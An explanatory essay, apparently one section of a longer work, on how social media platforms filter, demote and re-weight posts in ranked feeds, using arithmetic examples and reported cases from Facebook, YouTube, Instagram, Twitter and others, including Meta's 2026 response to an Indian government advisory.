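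A low cap also erases differences between harmless posts. With a cap of 500, a close friend's wedding photograph that scored 5,000 ties with a passable joke that scored 510. A platform could avoid this by demoting flagged posts by position, for instance by moving each one down fifty places regardless of its score.

Facebook did cap one weight, but not the total score. Live video could carry a weight of up to 600, and after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021 the company limited it to 60, according to Merrill and Oremus. That cuts live video's contribution to a score by at most 90%, so a post that got all of its billion points from that weight would still have 100 million.

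Demoting a post by multiplying its score by a fraction also fails when the score is negative, as it can be in a system like X's. Halving −10 gives −5, which is a higher score. Unless the software handles negative scores separately, the demotion will promote the posts that users are predicted to dislike most.

A filter avoids all these problems because it ignores the score, but whatever it misses goes on to a ranker that may favour it.

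### What a ranker does with the posts a filter misses

If 100 of 10,000 candidate posts are harmful and a filter removes 90 of them without flagging any harmless ones, 10 of the remaining 9,910 posts are harmful. Real classifiers are usually less accurate than this. If the feed were filled at random from the remaining posts, about one post in a thousand would be harmful.

But the software picks posts by predicted engagement. Suppose each remaining harmful post is five times as likely to be picked as a harmless one, because people react to it. Then

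harmful share of the feed = (10 × 5) / (10 × 5 + 9,900) = 50 / 9,950 ≈ 0.5%

The ranker has made harmful posts five times as common in the feed as in the pool. With 35 posts in a feed, a user would see a harmful post about once every six times they opened the app.

A slight bias in the scores is enough to produce that factor of five, because a small average advantage matters more when the ranker is more selective. Suppose the scores of harmless posts follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful posts follow the same curve shifted upwards by 0.6 standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out scores are). If the ranker showed the top half of the pool, a harmful post would be about one and a half times as likely to be shown as a harmless one. A ranker that shows 35 posts out of 10,000 takes only those at the high end of the curve, where the ratio is about five.

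The filter in this example still prevents about 90% of the exposure to harmful posts, which would take up 4.8% of the feed (500 / 10,400) without it. It also catches 90% of harmful posts, but the two figures match only because the ten missed posts are no more engaging than the ninety caught ones.

The harmful posts that a filter misses are probably not typical, because blatant posts are the easiest to detect and people who want an audience learn how to avoid detection. Suppose there are 9,900 harmless posts and 100 harmful ones. Each of the 90 blatant harmful posts is twice as likely to be picked for the feed as a harmless post, and each of the 10 subtle ones is 32 times as likely, so the average for harmful posts is five times. Without a filter, harmful posts fill 4.8% of the feed. After a filter removes the blatant ones, the share is 320 / 10,220, or 3.1%. The filter has caught 90% of harmful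 posts but reduced their share of the feed by only about a third.

A platform should count views of harmful posts, but many published figures measure something else. In 2018 Facebook said that, of the posts it removed, its systems had found 96% of those with nudity and 52% of those with hate speech before anyone reported them. These percentages don't measure how many harmful posts Facebook missed or how many people saw them.

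### Does engagement rise near the line?

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave a reason to expect the most engaging posts to be among those a filter lets through. He wrote in a November 2018 note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (reproduced in full in a Dutch health ministry file, VWS, 2020), that wherever Facebook draws the line for what it allows, people engage more on average with posts as they get close to it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Facebook calls such posts borderline content. His examples include revealing photographs that stop short of nudity, and offensive posts that fall outside the company's definition of hate speech.

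If this is right, stricter rules can't solve the problem by themselves. When a platform bans revealing photographs, it creates a new line, and the photographs just inside that line become the most rewarding to post. Zuckerberg's remedy was to show posts to fewer people the closer they come to the line, so that creators have no reason to approach it. This is the best argument for using demotions alongside filters, since a filter doesn't reduce the reach of a post that barely passes.

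The penalty has to be larger than the advantage it is meant to cancel. Suppose a borderline post gets three times as many reactions per view as a tame one. If Facebook halves its views, the author still gets one and a half times as many reactions as they would from the tame post. Facebook has to cut views by more than two-thirds before the borderline post gets fewer reactions. Demotion also takes views from people who have broken no rule. It makes classification harder too, because the classifier must estimate how close a post is to the line as well as which side it is on.

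The note illustrates the pattern with curves but gives no engagement figures, so outsiders cannot check it. Some other evidence supports it. According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on toxic posts, low-quality political news and health misinformation. This finding covers only the angry reaction, the least used of the six.

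*Understanding Engagement with U.S. (Mis)Information News Sources on Facebook* (Edelson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), a study from outside Facebook, measured engagement with 7.5 million posts from 2,551 American news publishers around the 2020 election. In every political group, from far left to far right, posts from publishers with a reputation for misinformation had higher median engagement than those from other publishers.

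This supports Zuckerberg's claim only loosely. The researchers classified publishers, so they didn't measure how close each post came to breaking a rule. They also counted total reactions, which depend on how many people the ranker showed a post to. If the ranker favoured provocative publishers, their posts would get more reactions even if people reacted to each view at the same rate. Facebook could easily run a proper test by showing posts to randomly chosen users, asking raters who hadn't seen the engagement figures to judge how close each post is to the line, and comparing reactions per view. The claim seems likely to be true for sex and insults, where it matches what newspapers have long known about their readers, but we have only Facebook's word that it holds for almost every category, wherever the line is.

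### When Facebook's demotions stopped working

In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook was supposed to demote posts from accounts that its outside fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false claims, but views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks and returned several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The Verge obtained an internal report on the problem, which also said that Facebook had failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

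The failure is an accidental experiment because it lets us compare the same accounts with and without the demotion. If views go up by 30% when a demotion stops, the demotion normally prevents about 23% (0.30 / 1.30) of the views those accounts would otherwise get and leaves the other 77%.

That is much weaker than Facebook's public description. In 2018 the company said that posts lost an average of 80% of their future views once fact-checkers rated them false. Undoing that loss would multiply views by five, a 400% increase. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the 80% applied to individual posts rated false, while the 30% covered the accounts of repeat offenders, most of whose posts fact-checkers may never have looked at. The failure may also have been partial. If only half of the demotions stopped working, a complete failure might have raised views by 60%, which would mean that demotion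 normally prevents 37.5% of views. But 30% was the peak, so the average rise must have been smaller.

According to the internal report, the failure also exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This probably means that up to half of all views passed through software in which demotions might not be working. It doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful.

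Meta confirmed five episodes, but a spokesman said the fault had no meaningful long-term impact because only a "very small" number of posts are eligible for demotion. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, pointed out that the company offered no data to support this. Meta's description could be accurate even if views rose by 30%, because a 30% rise from a low starting point can be a tiny share of all views. That rise could still amount to a great many views of false claims.

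The fault had been in the software since 2019 without a noticeable effect, and the public learned of it only because someone leaked the report. Facebook's separate system for deleting rule-breaking posts kept working normally. Demotions can easily fail unnoticed because the posts are allowed on the platform and users don't know where in the feed they should have been. A platform could detect such failures by continually comparing how many views demoted posts get with how many similar posts get when they aren't demoted.

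Facebook has deliberately turned off safety measures for some of its users, who then saw more misinformation, low-quality posts and sexual or shocking content, Merrill and Oremus reported. Comparing two groups at the same time gives better evidence than a software fault, because news events affect both groups. The comparison shows that the measures had an effect, though the newspaper account doesn't give its size.

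### YouTube's borderline videos

Outsiders measured one of YouTube's demotions while it was taking effect, which is a rarer kind of check. In January 2019 the company announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos promoting fake cures or claiming that the Earth is flat. People could still find these videos by searching or subscribing. In December YouTube reported an average 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

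*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) tracked YouTube's recommendations from outside the company. Software repeatedly visited videos from more than a thousand popular news and information channels and recorded what YouTube suggested watching next. A classifier then estimated whether each suggested video promoted a conspiracy theory. Such recommendations became much rarer in the months after YouTube announced the change, then partly rebounded. By early 2020 they were about 40% less common than at the time of the announcement.

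The outside figure is lower than YouTube's, but both could be correct. YouTube measured minutes spent watching all videos it defined as borderline, while the researchers measured how often YouTube suggested conspiracy videos. The researchers' software also had no viewing history, so they could detect a change that applied to everybody, but not whether people who already watched conspiracy videos still got plenty of them. The partial recovery is the more useful finding, because a single company figure for the whole period would have hidden it.

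### Protections for teenagers

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, with stricter default settings for younger users, in September 2024. By April 2025 at least 54 million existed, according to PPC Land's *Instagram brings 13 content ratings and limited content setting to India* (2026). The protections include filters on what the app recommends, so these accounts can be used to test how well filters work for users the platform has particular reason to protect.

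In spring 2025 two American campaign groups, Design It For Us and Accountable Tech, had five young people run Instagram Teen Accounts for two weeks. Instagram recommended sensitive material to all five, including, for four of them, posts about body image and disordered eating. Meta replied that the report was flawed and had identified only 61 sensitive posts, less than 0.3% of what the testers had probably seen.

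The two sides disagreed less about the numbers than it seemed. Sixty-one posts over five accounts and fourteen days is 0.87 per account per day. A filter can keep 99.7% of a feed clean and still let through nearly one sensitive post a day, because teenagers see so many posts. Whether that is acceptable depends on the content, since a daily post about starving oneself is more serious than a daily crude joke. Five accounts are far too few to estimate what a typical teenager sees, and campaigners decided what counted as sensitive.

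A larger test followed in September. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), by the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar with academic researchers and campaign groups, examined 47 of Instagram's safety features. The testers judged that 30 of them no longer existed or didn't work, 9 worked with limitations, and 8 worked as described. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. Many of the features concern messages, comments or time limits, so these counts are not a failure rate for recommendations. But Reuters confirmed one weakness that applies to filters generally. Instagram returned no results when a teenage test account searched for "skinny thighs", but returned material related to eating disorders when a reporter typed the two words without a space.

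Reuters also obtained an internal Meta study, described in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and looked at samples of what Instagram had shown them over three months. Eating disorder adjacent content, such as prominent displays of body parts and judgements about body types, made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, and 3.3% of what the others saw. Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the content that its researchers considered sensitive for teenagers.

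The 98.5% figure is less bad than it sounds, because Meta built those tools to find posts that break its rules, and most of this content didn't. The study also covered the 2023–24 school year, before Teen Accounts existed. The comparison between the two groups is more worrying, because an average for all teenagers would hide the difference. Teenagers who feel bad about their bodies may linger on such posts, which leads the ranker to show them more, or the posts may make them feel worse. The study couldn't separate these explanations, and both may be true. Either way, the posts that a filter misses are concentrated in the feeds of particular people, possibly the ones it was meant to protect.

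Meta has since tightened the rules. In October 2025 it began to align what teenagers see with PG-13, the American film rating that warns parents about material unsuitable for children under 13. In April 2026 it extended this to India, with a stricter optional tier called Limited Content. Teenagers can no longer follow accounts that regularly share inappropriate material, or see posts from any they already follow, according to Rediff's *Instagram Tightens Teen Content Controls in India* (2026). Instagram also won't recommend these accounts to them.

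Once Instagram has identified an account, it blocks every later post from it, including posts that a filter on individual posts would miss because of their clever wording. But Instagram needs enough past posts to judge an account, so someone who opens a new one isn't blocked at first. Meta acknowledges that the new protections aren't perfect, and the 2025 tests can't show how well they work because the tests came before the changes.

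### Instagram in India

On 10 October 2026 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent Meta an advisory about the systems that recommend posts on Facebook and Instagram. The ministry asked Meta to make sure these systems don't repeatedly recommend misleading, manipulated or out-of-context material, or cause "disproportionate exposure of users to a single or limited set of narratives", according to The New Indian Express' *Centre asks Meta to ensure recommendation systems do not expose users to* (2026). It also asked for faster review of posts that gain a large audience through recommendations and might cause violence or disorder. The ministry asked Meta to act immediately and report back, according to Prokerala's *Govt asks Meta to review Facebook and Instagram recommendation systems* (2026).

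The ministry had been pressing Meta for months. Outlook Business' *India vs Meta* (2026) reported that officials asked in August why fake material kept reappearing after people had flagged it, though government sources denied ordering a general overhaul of the algorithms. The October advisory named no particular incident, but it came during protests in Delhi over a revision of the electoral rolls. Free Press Journal's *Centre Asks Meta To Review Instagram, Facebook Algorithms To Curb Misleading Content* (2026) reported that digital-rights advocates worried it could lead to censorship. Their concern is understandable, because the "limited set of narratives" that a government finds disproportionate during a protest may well be the protesters' views.

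In *An Update on the Content We Recommend on Instagram in India*, published on 16 November, Meta said that more capable AI models now check posts against its recommendation guidelines before users see them, so Instagram relies less on people reporting or hiding posts afterwards. The company has tuned the systems for India to recognise material that people there say they don't want, including sexually suggestive and violent posts. Meta says that, as a result, users in India now report recommended content about half as often as they did a year ago. Singh (2026) notes in *Meta details Instagram recommendation changes in India following Government review request* that Meta credited user feedback for the changes and didn't mention the advisory.

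These checks filter only recommendations. According to Prokerala's *Reports of unwanted Instagram recommendations in India halved over past year* (2026), they cover posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, which appear in Explore, Reels and the main feed. An account's followers can still see a post that fails the checks. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* states that a different system handles posts from followed accounts, so the new checks presumably don't affect how those posts are ranked.

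The halving is encouraging, but it is a figure about reports. The number of reports depends on two things:

reports per view = share of views that are of unwanted posts × chance that a viewer reports one

Suppose that a year ago 2% of recommended views were of unwanted posts and viewers reported 1% of those, or two reports per 10,000 views. The report rate would halve if the unwanted share fell to 1%, which is what Meta implies. It would also halve if the share stayed at 2% and viewers became half as likely to report, perhaps because they had stopped expecting a response or were tapping "Not Interested" instead.

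Reports can also fall faster than unwanted content when a filter mainly catches the posts that people report most. Suppose half the views of unwanted content are of blatant posts, which viewers report 1.8% of the time, and half are of subtle ones, which they report 0.2% of the time. The total is again two reports per 10,000 views. If a better filter removes 56% of the blatant posts and none of the subtle ones, reports fall by about half but unwanted content falls by only 28%.

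At least some of the decline is probably real, because Meta strengthened its checks over the same period and halving is a big change. But Meta published the ratio without the underlying numbers or a comparison group, and "half as often" could mean per view or per user. The company could resolve most of this uncertainty by having reviewers label random samples of recommended posts from before and after the change. A better test would keep the old checks for a small group of adult users and compare them with adults under the new checks in the same month. Reviewers would also need to examine a sample of the posts the new models blocked, because a filter that blocks many harmless posts would reduce reports too.

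The figure is even weaker evidence of whether Meta has done what the ministry asked. It covers a year, and the advisory was only 37 days old when Meta published the figure, so most of the decline probably came before the advisory. Meta's examples were sexual and violent posts, while the advisory was mainly about misleading material and public order. Users are less likely to report misleading posts than violent ones, because someone who believes a false caption has no reason to report it.

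This kind of filter also couldn't meet the ministry's demand for a range of narratives, because the models check one post at a time. A feed of thirty-five posts that all take the same side can pass every check. Preventing that would require a rule for the whole list, like the one X uses for repeated authors.

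## What happens when a platform changes what its score rewards?

Filters and demotions act on particular posts. A platform can also change the scoring formula for every post at once, by altering a weight or by adding a new term:

score = Σ (weight × predicted engagement) + a × predicted survey answer + b × quality

The survey term estimates how the user would answer a question about the post, such as whether it was worth their time. Quality is a property of the post that is the same for every user, such as how informative trained raters would find it. The platform needs a model to estimate each new term, but the models that predict likes and replies don't change.

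In the first scoring example, the photograph had 0.20 points and the argument had 0.25. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of calling the photograph worth their time and a 20% chance of saying so about the argument. The new score multiplies that chance by *a* and adds the result to each item's points. The argument still leads by 0.27 to 0.26 when *a* is 0.1, but the photograph leads by 0.32 to 0.29 when *a* is 0.2.

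According to *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023), employees usually choose such numbers by hand, drawing on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which give a new version to randomly chosen users and compare them with users who keep the old one. The tests matter because a company has goals beyond the formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the formula that orders a feed from the measures a company uses to decide which formula to launch. The paper draws on a day-long workshop with 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. Launch tests typically last a week or two and track clicks, views and quality, while the company as a whole pursues daily users and revenue. Changing *a* alters what the ranker maximises each time someone opens the app, but the company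 still puts visits first if it rejects every value of *a* that reduces them.

### Facebook's points for conversation

In 2017 Facebook began to count each of its five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) as five likes. Merrill and Oremus reported that the company took an emoji reaction as a sign of a stronger impression because choosing one takes one more step than tapping "like". Facebook also tended to put high weights on new features it wanted people to use. In public it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg encouraged users to tap "angry" to show that they disliked something, although this led Facebook to show them more posts of the same kind.

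A bigger change came in January 2018, when Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour contact with friends and family over passive viewing, which research suggested was worse for well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in internal documents that the company was also worried about a decline in comments and original posts. Its new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or message. It then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before any multipliers, two significant comments earned a post 60 points, so a quarrel between two commenters could count for more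 than 50 likes.

The change worked as a way to increase interaction. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

The new ranking had no measurable effect on general well-being, the value Zuckerberg had announced. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people that year and found no difference in well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months, according to documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A similar comparison found that 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. Hagey and Horwitz describe other surveys from the summer of 2018 in which many users felt their feeds had got worse. Those complaints are weaker evidence about the formula if the surveys had no comparison group, since feeds can get worse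 for other reasons.

Facebook's researchers thought reshares caused much of the harm. One part of the score, "downstream MSI", ranked posts higher if people were likely to share or comment on them further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing its role for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Staff then proposed extending it to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

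Employees had a good reason to want the downstream prediction removed from every post's score. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for a month-long test in countries at risk of violence, noted that the classifier for political posts missed many of them in those countries. Removing the prediction from all posts wouldn't depend on the classifier or require anyone to judge individual posts. But it would also reduce the reach of harmless posts that people would have shared.

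Facebook went further in 2021 and removed all the weight it gave to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Two other platforms at the 2024 workshop used different weights for politics and health.

### The angry reaction

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had linked angry reactions to misinformation and toxic posts. They also found that political figures were exploiting the reaction. In April the company introduced a way to demote posts with unusually many angry reactions. The main formula still counted each angry reaction as several likes, so the same reaction could raise a post in one part of the system and lower it in another.

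Staff proposed to cut the weight of several reactions that July, and later in the year suggested leaving "love" and "sad" at four likes because they were safer. The company dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute, preferring not to treat some emotions as worth more than others. It gave way in 2020, after further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. These are the weights that Merrill and Oremus report, in likes:

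| Date | Love and sad | Haha and wow | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

After the last change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Activity on Facebook did not change. On this evidence, there was no trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active, although the company had spent more than a year debating one.

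The newspaper account doesn't give the size of the improvement. Facebook changed other weights in the same tuning, so the change to the angry reaction's weight may not account for all of the improvement. Single-character comments, for instance, had been worth 15 likes and were now worth nothing.

Some critics thought the story was misleading. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", suggested that Facebook had singled out anger, when all five reactions had the same weight. Wolfe (2021) added in *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait* that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. One commentator she quoted concluded that love mattered about 25 times as much as anger in deciding what people saw.

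The critics are right that Facebook didn't set out to reward anger in particular, and the arithmetic also holds for the total number of points. If each angry reaction counts as five likes, a week's angry reactions add up to about 2.1 billion points, compared with 55 billion from love reactions and 63 billion from ordinary likes. Angry reactions therefore make up less than 2% of the three combined.

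But a ranker compares posts with one another, and angry reactions are not spread evenly. Suppose a family photograph is likely to get 40 likes and 4 loves from a thousand viewers, and a false story 20 likes and 10 angry reactions. If each reaction counts as five likes, the false story wins by 70 to 60. With the September 2020 weights, which count a love as two likes and an angry reaction as zero, it loses by 48 to 20. The billions of loves on other posts don't affect this comparison. The rarity of the angry reaction may explain why removing its weight did little harm, since most posts lost almost nothing and those that lost a lot were disproportionately the ones Facebook wanted to show less.

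### "Bad for the world"

Later in 2020 Facebook tried adding a prediction to the score instead of changing an existing weight. It had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be called bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts.

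The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. The article doesn't report how much the first version reduced visits, or how much less the second version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts. A Facebook spokesman said the company never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

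Facebook's choice of question was partly tactical. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" wording because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. An innocuous question can make a controversial demotion easier to defend, because the company can say that users asked for it. The answers may still reflect what users think, but anyone relying on the survey should know how the company picked the question.

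After the American election that November, Zuckerberg also agreed to give more weight to a secret quality score for news publishers. Employees said mainstream outlets such as CNN became much more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Media Matters (2020), a campaign group, found that right-leaning pages kept their usual engagement in the 20 days after the election. Both accounts could be right if the contested election increased interest in those pages enough to make up for their lower ranking. Some employees wanted to keep the "nicer news feed", but Facebook said it had always meant the change to be temporary.

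### What people engage with and what they say they want

Facebook never published a full comparison of what its formula chose with what users said they wanted, but outside researchers made one for Twitter. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranker, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

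Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than those in the chronological feed, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and expressed more anger, by 0.47. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological one. For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. People felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

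When the researchers asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the ranked feed did slightly better overall, by 0.06, but worse for political tweets, by 0.18. This is good evidence that an engagement ranker doesn't simply give people what they want. The comparison with followed accounts shows that the ranker was adding hostility beyond what people had let in through their choice of accounts.

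The researchers then simulated a different score, in which a tweet got 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly twenty tweets made up a new feed, which was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

The new feed achieved this almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own group fell, but hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A platform that gave people what they said they wanted could therefore make their feed more pleasant while showing them more of what they already believed. As a small fix, the team broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side, but it worked by adding a value that users hadn't stated.

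Twenty tweets is a small pool, and Twitter's engagement ranker had picked half of them. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to see. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. More fundamentally, nobody used the simulated feed, so the experiment did not measure whether people would have visited Twitter less often.

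### Survey and quality signals over time

Platform staff have more evidence on that question. Participants at the 2024 workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality signal increase long-term retention, meaning more people keep coming back. Two public examples support this belief. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms, including those for clickbait, from the scores used for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

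If the companies had decided after two weeks, YouTube would have rejected a change that later proved beneficial, and Facebook would have concluded that its quality terms were bad for business.

The 2024 evidence on surveys was thinner. Five of the seven platforms already used predicted survey answers in ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms also reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

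Users' answers are difficult to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on wording. Users can respond quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger other people. On five-point scales, people mostly choose 4 or 5.

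In their mathematical model, Milli, Pierson and Garg show why such noise matters. If publishers don't react, the best weight for a signal, from the user's point of view, is proportional to

how well the signal separates valued posts from others / variance of the prediction

Suppose a survey answer separates valued posts from other posts three times as well as a like does, but predictions of the answer have nine times the variance. The survey answer should then get only a third of the like's weight. A platform can have a sound reason to rely on a worse measure of what people value, at least until it collects more answers. The researchers also calculated weights from data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The weights that were best for users also reduced misinformation, although the researchers hadn't aimed for that.

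Companies have published more on this since 2024. Meta's researchers tested a survey question that asks users how likely they are to return to the platform to view more posts like the one shown. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63,708 answers from 18 countries predicted whether someone would return the next day better than clicks, likes or two other survey questions did. Meta then added a model that predicts the answers to the last stage of ranking. Engagement, retention and content quality all improved in the test, which lasted 14 days according to the paper's published version.

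Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a way to add a survey without changing the rest of the system. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests. It trains a small model to predict the answers from the main ranker's existing predictions, then adds the model's output as a term in the final ranking formula. In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's rules fell by 0.34%.

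The new term in the score may not account for all of the gain, because Meta also used the survey model to choose which videos entered the pool and to train retrieval models. A high rating also doesn't show that a video is good for the viewer, as the earlier case of dieting videos and eating disorders illustrates.

Kuaishou's app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and under 2% of those questions get a response, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer. Unlike Meta's extra layer, the paper's method also adjusts the main ranking model. In a seven-day test, watch time rose by about half a percent in both settings tested, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% in one and 1.1% in the other. Kuaishou put the system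 into regular use, and *DrEM* (2026) treats it as an established baseline.

Pinterest ran a longer test, using behaviour instead of a survey. It trained its system to predict whether people would return to posts they had saved, then compared groups of about 12 million users for two months in 2025. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited posts rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Returning to a saved post is probably a better sign of value than a first click, but it isn't the same as returning to the app.

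The newer disclosures therefore fill part of the gap that Cunningham and colleagues found, by providing public evidence that survey predictions can improve retention over a week or two. Nobody has published a test of a year or more, which is how long Facebook might have needed to learn that its quality terms were helping.

### How publishers adapt

All of these tests compare users who see different rankings of much the same posts. Over a longer period, a new score also changes the posts themselves.

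In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that MSI was rewarding divisive material. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about self-care and animals did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

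Political parties reacted in the same way. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80% because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

The model by Milli, Pierson and Garg makes this precise. Two publishers compete for one user, and each can spend effort to increase particular kinds of engagement. When neither can gain by changing course,

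effort spent on an action ∝ weight of the action / cost of manipulating it

If an action's weight rises from 1 to 30 and the action becomes no harder to perform, the model predicts that people will put 30 times as much effort into it relative to other actions. A one-character comment is about as easy to leave as a like but had 15 times the weight, so it was an obvious way to game the score, and people did use such comments to push posts up the feed.

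In the model, both publishers make the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the user sees the same order as before. Only the publishers lose, by wasting work. This result assumes that the value of each post is fixed. But by its own account, the Polish party wrote nastier posts to collect comments, and its followers saw those posts whichever party ranked first.

It is harder to say how common this was. Peretti had a financial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, before MSI existed. Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2019 report that articles on abortion, religion and guns did well after the change, but this could be due to ranking, the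 supply of such articles, or both. Researchers have the same difficulty with Facebook's later changes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists as open questions whether the changes mainly affected untrustworthy sources and how much of the decline in visibility came from publishers posting less.

Even so, the case for adaptation is fairly strong. Publishers with different interests gave Facebook similar accounts in several countries, and they had an obvious motive to adapt and could see how their own posts performed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this effect could be serious even where ranked feeds don't change an individual's beliefs in the short term. An ordinary A/B test would miss it, because both groups of users see posts from the same publishers. Facebook's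 finding that MSI had no effect on well-being therefore cannot rule out harm from posts getting worse for everyone. By the same reasoning, the benefit of setting the angry reaction's weight to zero may have grown once publishers noticed that outrage helped them less.

### Do values always cost engagement?

Some changes clearly reduce engagement. The first "bad for the world" model reduced visits to Facebook. In an experiment around the 2020 election, removing reshared posts from some people's feeds substantially reduced content from untrustworthy sources but also reduced clicks and reactions, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Dropping engagement ranking altogether reduces engagement more. When researchers gave people a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.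 The share of posts from untrustworthy sources also rose by 70% on Facebook. The ordinary ranking had included quality terms as well as engagement.

Platforms probably haven't found the weights that bring the most visits, so changing the weights to follow stated values won't necessarily reduce engagement. If they had found them, any change would bring fewer visits. Staff at the 2024 workshop said that the effect of each weight on retention is hard to estimate and that there is no agreed method for estimating it. Facebook's decision to count a reaction as five likes was an educated guess, and correcting a guess can improve both the content and the business.

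Even when the weights are already the best possible, a small change does little harm, because the loss near a peak grows roughly with the square of the change. If a full-strength demotion reduces visits by 1%, a half-strength one reduces them by about 0.25%, which a short test may not detect. It may still deliver about half of the benefit. The second "bad for the world" version fits this pattern, though it isn't a clean test because it also covered more posts.

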